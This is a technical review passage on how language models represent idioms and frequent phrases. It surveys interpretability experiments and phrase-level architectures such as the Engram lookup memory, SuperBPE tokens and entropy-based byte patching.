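The researchers patched different positions to find out how each reading of the idiom reaches the final prediction. Information can travel through "because", the token right after the idiom, or directly from the idiom's tokens to the end of the sentence. They isolated the direct route by replacing the vectors at the idiom with those from a paraphrase while restoring the original signals at "because". The table gives the largest change in any layer.

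| Route changed | Paraphrase copied in | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Removing literal information from the direct route has the largest effect, which suggests that this route mainly carries the literal reading. After layer 4, the vectors at "because" resemble the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one. The two routes also favour different readings in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models.

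### Which reading prevails

Context largely determines how a model interprets an idiom. Oh and colleagues added an opening sentence that suggested one reading, such as "His breath rattled after every step" or "The vending machine ate his coins". They kept only the cases where this sentence shifted the model's predictions toward that reading.

Disabling the MLP in layer 1 lowered F by 0.33 even after a literal context, so the model must have begun to retrieve the figurative meaning anyway. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then favoured the literal reading, because disabling it raised F and lowered L. This is one way a model can store a meaning for "kick the bucket" and still understand a sentence about a real bucket.

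Without context, the preferred reading also depends on the model. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models what a phrase means. Some models leaned towards the figurative meaning, while Mistral's Mixtral showed almost no preference. Models with a stronger figurative preference were generally better at identifying figurative meanings.

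### Where the literal meaning survives

If a model can retrieve "die" for "kick the bucket" and still give "angry" a reasonable probability, it has stored something about the whole phrase without losing the parts. The model as a whole then doesn't treat the phrase as "atomic" in the strictest sense, in which the parts become unrecoverable. This doesn't show whether the parts can be recovered from the vector at "bucket".

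The literal information could also come from the vector at "kick", which the end of the sentence can still attend to. Oh and colleagues replaced the vectors at all of the idiom's tokens together, so their experiment can't show which token supplied the literal reading, and the result is compatible with token erasure at the last word. An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by blocking attention to "kick" and "the" after the idiom and checking whether "angry" remains likely.

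To explain the direct route, Oh and colleagues suggest that early layers compress the idiom into a unified representation, which later layers can "retokenize" into a literal one. But the later layers may not need to do this, since they can read the literal words from the positions where they first appeared.

The vector at an idiom's last word also varies with context. When Oh and colleagues converted each layer's outputs at that position into provisional predictions, those from the attention layers began, at around layer 8, to favour the reading that matched the context. A model may retrieve a stored meaning in its early layers, but it adjusts that meaning to the sentence before passing it on.

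### Idioms compared with familiar literal phrases

A model could treat an idiom differently from other phrases because its meaning is unusual or because its sequence of words is familiar. *Are Frequent Phrases Directly Retrieved like Idioms?* (Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2023) came closest to separating these explanations. It used 48 sets of three phrases, such as "spill the beans" (an idiom), "spill the milk" (literal and frequent) and "spill the rice" (literal and rare). The idiom and the frequent literal phrase had similar frequencies in a large web corpus. Because they also share a verb, their endings should be about equally predictable from those frequencies.

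The researchers measured surprisal, which is the model's loss on the last word, so lower values mean a more predictable ending. These are the medians for four sizes of GPT-2:

| Model | Idiom | Frequent literal phrase | Rare literal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.36 | 6.43 | 12.7 |
| Medium | 4.59 | 6.66 | 12.2 |
| Large | 3.96 | 6.71 | 12.4 |
| XL | 2.41 | 4.46 | 8.00 |

The three larger models predict the endings of idioms statistically significantly better than those of frequent literal phrases, although the difference is much smaller than the gap between frequent and rare phrases. The smallest model shows no significant difference. Among other kinds of model, BERT also shows no significant difference, and one older recurrent network predicts the frequent literal phrases better than the idioms.

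In an experiment, 90 people read idioms and frequent literal phrases at about the same speed, and both faster than rare phrases. Rambelli and colleagues conclude that people and models process idioms and frequent phrases "more holistically than compositionally". Surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is, can't support that conclusion, because phrase counts alone would also make the endings of both easy to predict. Even GPT-2 XL's median surprisal for idiom endings corresponds to a probability below 20%, so most of these idioms are much less predictable than "United States".

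None of these studies compares how a model internally processes idioms with how it processes equally predictable literal phrases. The 48 sets would suit this comparison. If the early heads that matter for "spill the beans" mattered just as much for "spill the milk", familiarity would explain their role better than figurative meaning.

Comparisons with other literal text are harder to interpret. *How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?* (Tian, James and Son, 2023) examined 838 idioms in three BERT-type models. The vectors for a word such as "bush" were more similar between two literal sentences than between a literal sentence and one containing "beat around the bush". The word also received less attention from the rest of the sentence when it was part of an idiom. But the literal sentences used "bush" in freely chosen phrases, so the difference could come from the fixed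 wording, the figurative meaning or both. *Attention on Multiword Expressions* (Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues, 2025) found that additional training on tasks such as grammatical labelling changed how much attention idioms received in each layer of similar models.

If models stored idioms as wholes and built other phrases from their parts, a measure of compositionality should tell the two apart. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up* tests this on idioms matched with non-idiomatic expressions. Compositionality scores calculated from the models' vectors did poorly at identifying the idioms. The scores also depended strongly on phrase length, while human ratings did not.

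Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, tested whether frequency or predictability makes an idiom more like a single unit. They hid one word of an idiom at a time and measured how much this changed the sentence's similarity to a paraphrase:

contribution of a word = |similarity with the full idiom − similarity with the word hidden|

An idiom is more decomposable when its words contribute more to its figurative meaning. In one version of BERT, frequent idioms were less decomposable, but the predictability of the last word had no significant effect. Mi and colleagues take the frequency effect as a sign that models represent common idioms as wholes. However, the effect didn't appear in the other models they tested, and no version of their decomposability measure had a correlation above 0.24 with human ratings.

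## Models built to treat short phrases as units

Researchers can also build phrase units into a model and see what changes. Some recent models look up a stored vector for every short token sequence. Others have single tokens for phrases such as "by the way", or group text into units according to how predictable it is. These designs show what phrase units are useful for, but they are only indirect evidence about models without built-in phrase units.

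### A lookup table for short sequences

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced Engram, a memory module developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They argue that ordinary transformers waste early layers on detokenization, rebuilding the same names and stock phrases each time these appear. As an example, they reproduce an earlier analysis of the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers of an ordinary model, the vector represents a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 it represents the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and only in layer 6 Diana herself.

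Engram replaces some of this work with a table. At each token position, it does the following:

1. Convert tokens to a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. Take the last two tokens and, separately, the last three.
3. Apply eight hash functions (fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number) to each of the two sequences. Every function has its own table.
4. Join the 16 rows into one memory vector, e.
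5. Calculate a gate α between 0 and 1 that measures how well e fits the context.
6. Multiply the memory's content by α and add it to the residual stream.

Hashing is necessary because there are too many possible sequences to give each one its own row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large model that uses Engram, has about 99,000 distinct tokens after step 1, so there are almost 10 billion possible pairs. Each of its tables has about 16 million rows, so roughly 600 possible pairs share each row, though most of these pairs never occur. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others, so the combination of rows identifies the phrase, much as a combination of neurons can identify "social security" in an ordinary model.

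The gate compares the memory with the residual stream h, which by this point contains information from earlier tokens. Two learned matrices convert e into a key k and a value v:

k = W_K e and v = W_V e

α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) ÷ √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its typical entry has size 1. If we ignore its learned weights, the number inside σ is √d times the cosine similarity of h and k. With d = 2,560, as in the main Engram model, √d is about 51, so a cosine of only 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07.

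The table below follows "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the module, with invented cosines and one token for each word and for the comma.

| Position | Sequences looked up | Cosine | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess | ", Princess" and "Diana, Princess" | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| of | "Princess of" and ", Princess of" | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Wales | "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" | 0.06 | 0.95 |

At "Wales", the three-token lookup first covers the whole title, "Princess of Wales", so the module can add a vector for it. An ordinary model would need several layers to build such a vector. The lookup can't identify Diana because her name is outside the window, so attention still has to bring that information forward.

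The lookup at "Wales" affects how the model represents the phrase after reading it. But the rows for "Princess of" can also store the fact that "Wales" often comes next. Engram could therefore lower a model's loss just by storing next-token statistics, even if none of its vectors represented a whole phrase.

### The comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's 5.7-billion-parameter memory, the researchers reduced the number of selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55.

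| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The gains on the two trivia tests are among the smallest, although one would expect a table of names and phrases to help most with factual recall.

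The researchers also varied how a model divides its inactive parameters, those it doesn't use for a given token, between experts and memory. In models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was lowest with about 20% to 25% in memory. In the larger model, it fell from 1.7248 without memory to 1.7109. With about 60% in memory, the models did no better than with experts alone. Replacing some of a model's experts with a table of short sequences can therefore improve the model, but replacing too many removes the benefit.

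Alibaba's Qwen team found a similar optimum but less benefit. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that, at a fixed total size, putting 25% of the parameters in n-gram tables gave the lowest loss, 1.197, compared with 1.202 without the tables. Benchmark scores did not clearly improve. When the team added tables without removing experts, the loss and most benchmark scores improved. As the tables grew larger, the loss kept falling after many benchmark scores had stopped rising.

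Results from smaller models are mixed too. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, added their own version of Engram to two ordinary transformers. It improved the 340-million-parameter model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose only from 55.6% to 55.8%, and prediction on two text collections became very slightly worse, even though the table added 2 billion parameters.

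### What fails when the memory is off

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in their trained model, it kept 29% to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, with TriviaQA the worst affected. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81% to 93%. The researchers note that the model had never trained without its memory, so the sudden change could have caused some of the damage.

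They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. Switching it off removed 71% of the model's TriviaQA score, but adding it had raised the score by only 1.9 points over a model without it, so most of the facts in Engram must be ones the model would otherwise have stored elsewhere. The experiment shows where this model stores its facts, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model stores them in a similar form.

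Two much larger models have since used the design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in two Engram modules, which look up sequences of two to four tokens (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, plus 51 billion in n-gram tables. Tables this large are practical because the row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can keep the tables in ordinary memory and fetch the rows in advance. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed a model by less than 3%.

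In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row in both models' tables to zero. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 of its 52.4 points on PopQA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 12.9 of 39.6. The DeepSeek model's answers were still well formed but factually wrong. Evidently, these models need the tables for information about particular names, but not to produce ordinary English, including its stock phrases.

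### Where the gates open

Cheng and colleagues published a figure showing the gates for several sentences. The gates open at the ends of names and fixed phrases, including "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales". In Chinese text, they open at the ends of phrases such as "Four Great Inventions". The model seems to detect a phrase as soon as it is complete.

However, Cheng and colleagues chose to display the gates that matched phrases best. The model calculates eight gates for every token because it has two memory modules and four parallel residual streams, and they say that some of these gates show no interpretable pattern. Their examples show that some gates match phrases, but not how often gates open for ordinary word pairs.

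Chen and colleagues measured this more systematically in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found that the gates are usually smaller for more frequent sequences. This held for every layer, sequence length and type of text they tested, but the correlation ranged from −0.63 to almost zero. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", they show a gate of 0.035 at "The" and 0.20 to 0.26 on the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". They describe the most frequent sequences as mostly function words and common phrases.

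A likely reason is that common phrases appear often enough in training for the rest of the network to learn them without the table. If so, "United States" may benefit less from the table than an obscure book title does. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare fixed phrases with loose pairs of similar frequency, so it is unclear whether a fixed phrase opens the gates more than its frequency alone would explain.

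The gates also depend on context, even for a loose pair such as "a good". In the second memory module, the sum of the squared gates for this pair was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" but only 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". Engram therefore has vectors for pairs that are not fixed phrases, and sometimes uses them.

Context matters even more for phrases with two meanings. If the rows for "break a leg" contained the meaning "good luck", the gate could close when a skier breaks a leg. But Yang and colleagues point out that a single gate scales the whole vector, so it can't let one meaning through and block another. Their version builds each memory from shared components and gives each component its own gate. *Lngram* (2026) instead selects rows using codes calculated from the model's internal vectors, so the same words can select different rows in different contexts.

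If common phrases needed their own vectors, removing hash collisions, which make them share rows with unrelated phrases, should help. Lin (2026) tested this in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* by giving private rows to the 100,000 most frequent pairs and the 100,000 most frequent triples. The loss was 4.480 with private rows and 4.481 without, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. Sharing rows therefore did no measurable harm in this test, but the model was small and trained on only 82 million tokens, so a longer test might find a benefit from private rows.

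### Do the early layers have less to do?

To test whether Engram takes work away from the early layers, Cheng and colleagues applied the model's output table to the vectors in every layer, which gives a provisional prediction at each one. With Engram, these predictions were closer to the final ones, especially in the early layers. The researchers also compared vectors at the last token of names in models with and without Engram, and found that layer 5 with Engram most resembled about layer 12 without it. They conclude that the lookup makes the model effectively deeper.

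The comparison of vectors fits this explanation well because it concerns names the model has just finished reading. The early predictions are weaker evidence. If the rows for "Princess of" favour "Wales", adding them to the residual stream will bring the provisional prediction closer to the final one, even if the model has not built any phrase sooner.

The position of the table provides another test. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that a single memory module worked best in layer 2 and became less useful in deeper layers. The Qwen team ran a similar test, with different results:

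| Layer with the table | None | 2 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.585 | 1.541 | 1.544 | 1.544 | 1.543 | 1.541 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 45.4 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

A table in layer 25 lowered the loss as much as one in layer 2. This is a problem for the idea that Engram helps by giving later layers a head start, because a vector added in layer 25 can't reach the 24 layers before it. Those layers may still benefit indirectly, since they no longer have to store what the table contains, but then the gain comes from extra storage rather than extra depth. The two teams used different architectures, so each result could be correct for its own model.

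Cheng and colleagues also argue that lookups free attention to handle distant text. They compared models that had the same loss before extra training on long texts. In a test that requires finding several facts hidden in a long text, Engram raised accuracy from 84% to 97%. Yang and colleagues didn't find a consistent benefit in their smaller models. On the hardest of their three search tests, accuracy fell from 22% to 15% in the 340-million-parameter model and from 26% to 17% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

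### Tokens that span several words

Engram adds phrase vectors to a model that still reads and writes one token at a time. SuperBPE, the 2025 tokenizer by Liu and colleagues, instead turns whole phrases into tokens. For the last part of its vocabulary, it lets merges cross the spaces between words, so "by the way" can become a single token.

Giving a phrase its own token is the most literal way to treat it as a unit. The model reads the phrase in one step, starts from one stored vector for it, and predicts it in one step, so it does not have to predict the words separately or combine them afterwards.

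Longer tokens also spread the difficulty of prediction more evenly. Suppose an ordinary model needs 5 bits to predict "by", 2 bits for "the" and 0.1 bits for "way". These tokens have 3, 4 and 4 bytes, counting the space before each word.

| Token | Bits | Bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| by | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| the | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| way | 0.1 | 4 | 0.03 |
| by the way | 7.1 | 11 | 0.65 |

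The total information is the same, but the model makes one moderately difficult prediction instead of a hard one, an easier one and a very easy one. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in models with 8 billion parameters. The SuperBPE model made fewer predictions with very high or very low loss per byte than a model with ordinary tokens. Its average loss per byte was slightly higher, but it scored 4 percentage points higher on average across 30 benchmarks.

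SuperBPE makes predictions more even in difficulty partly by absorbing common words such as "the", "of" and "to" into longer tokens, which removes many easy predictions. It merges text by frequency, so even "of the" can become a token. Its benefits therefore can't show that fixed phrases in particular should be units. SuperBPE also shortens sequences, which lets a model cover more text with the same amount of computation.

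### Units that end where the text becomes hard to predict

Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta introduced a design in 2024 that uses predictability directly. Their *Byte Latent Transformer* has no fixed vocabulary. A small language model reads the text byte by byte (a byte is one letter or space in English) and calculates how uncertain the next byte is:

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

The sum is over all possible next bytes b. When H rises above a chosen threshold, the next byte starts a new unit, called a patch. A small network then combines the bytes of each patch into one vector for the main transformer. In one of the paper's examples, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" is a patch by itself. The next patch runs from "e" to the end of the name, because everything after "Ge" is easy to predict.

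Suppose that after "the United " the small model gives "S" a probability of 80%, "K" 13% and "N" 7%. H is then 0.91 bits, so "S" joins the current patch if the threshold is 1 bit but starts a new one if the threshold is 0.5 bits. After "the United S", the next byte is almost certainly "t", so H falls to about 0.1 bits and the patch continues under either threshold.

Whether "United States" crosses a patch boundary depends on the threshold that the designers choose. The rule measures uncertainty before the model reads the next byte, so with the higher threshold, the "K" of "United Kingdom" would join the patch just as the "S" of "United States" does, although "K" is much less likely. A patch is therefore a stretch of text where the small model's uncertainty stayed low, and it need not be a phrase with a meaning of its own.

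The main transformer has one position for each patch, but a separate small network still predicts the text one byte at a time. A model can therefore represent a fixed phrase as one unit without writing it as one, contrary to a common assumption. Cheng and colleagues note that the Byte Latent Transformer also looks up hashed byte sequences, so the two designs share a component.

In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), Hwang, Wang and Gu dropped the separate small model and had the main network learn where to place boundaries during training. Their H-Net tends to start a new unit where the vectors of neighbouring bytes point in different directions. Because these boundaries are learned, they can reflect anything that helps the model predict text, not just how uncertain the next byte is.

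### From built-in units back to ordinary models

The gains from these designs show that giving a model information about short sequences directly can be useful, but they don't show that an ordinary model already has one unit for each phrase. If it did, a table of phrase vectors would mostly duplicate what the model already had, although the table could still help by freeing parameters for other purposes.

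Engram's units are also very different from the "atomic units" that Gordon and colleagues suggested. The module looks up every pair and triple of tokens, including "of the" and "a good". It adds the result to a residual stream that still contains the vector for the latest word, and later tokens can attend to the earlier words. A model with a stored vector for "Princess of Wales" therefore still has access to "Princess" and "Wales" separately.

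*Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about ordinary models. The researchers ran the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, and saved its vectors at the last token of each sequence. A smaller model then looked up these vectors as it processed text, and used a standard Engram table for sequences that weren't in the collection. It averaged 53.9 on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.4 with Engram alone and 52.0 without any memory.

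An ordinary model's vector at the last token of a short sequence therefore contains information that another model can use, even without the original context. But the saved vectors came from a much larger model and added storage that the other two versions lacked, which could explain the gain. The vectors may also represent the words separately, or what usually comes next, rather than the phrase as a unit.

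In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that some of the benefit doesn't require phrase vectors. They averaged the stored vectors of the last few tokens and added the result to a model's residual stream wherever the two pointed in similar directions. This raised six models' average scores on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points without further training. An average ignores word order, so it can't represent a phrase as a whole. It also contains no facts about particular names, which may be why PopQA scores rose by at most 0.3 points.

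Combining the two methods would make a better test. Researchers could fill the table from *Memory Grafting* with averages of the large model's vectors for the separate words, then compare its performance with the original table's. If the averages worked as well as the original vectors for "based on" but not for "social security", the large model's vector for "social security" would have to contain useful information that the average lacks.
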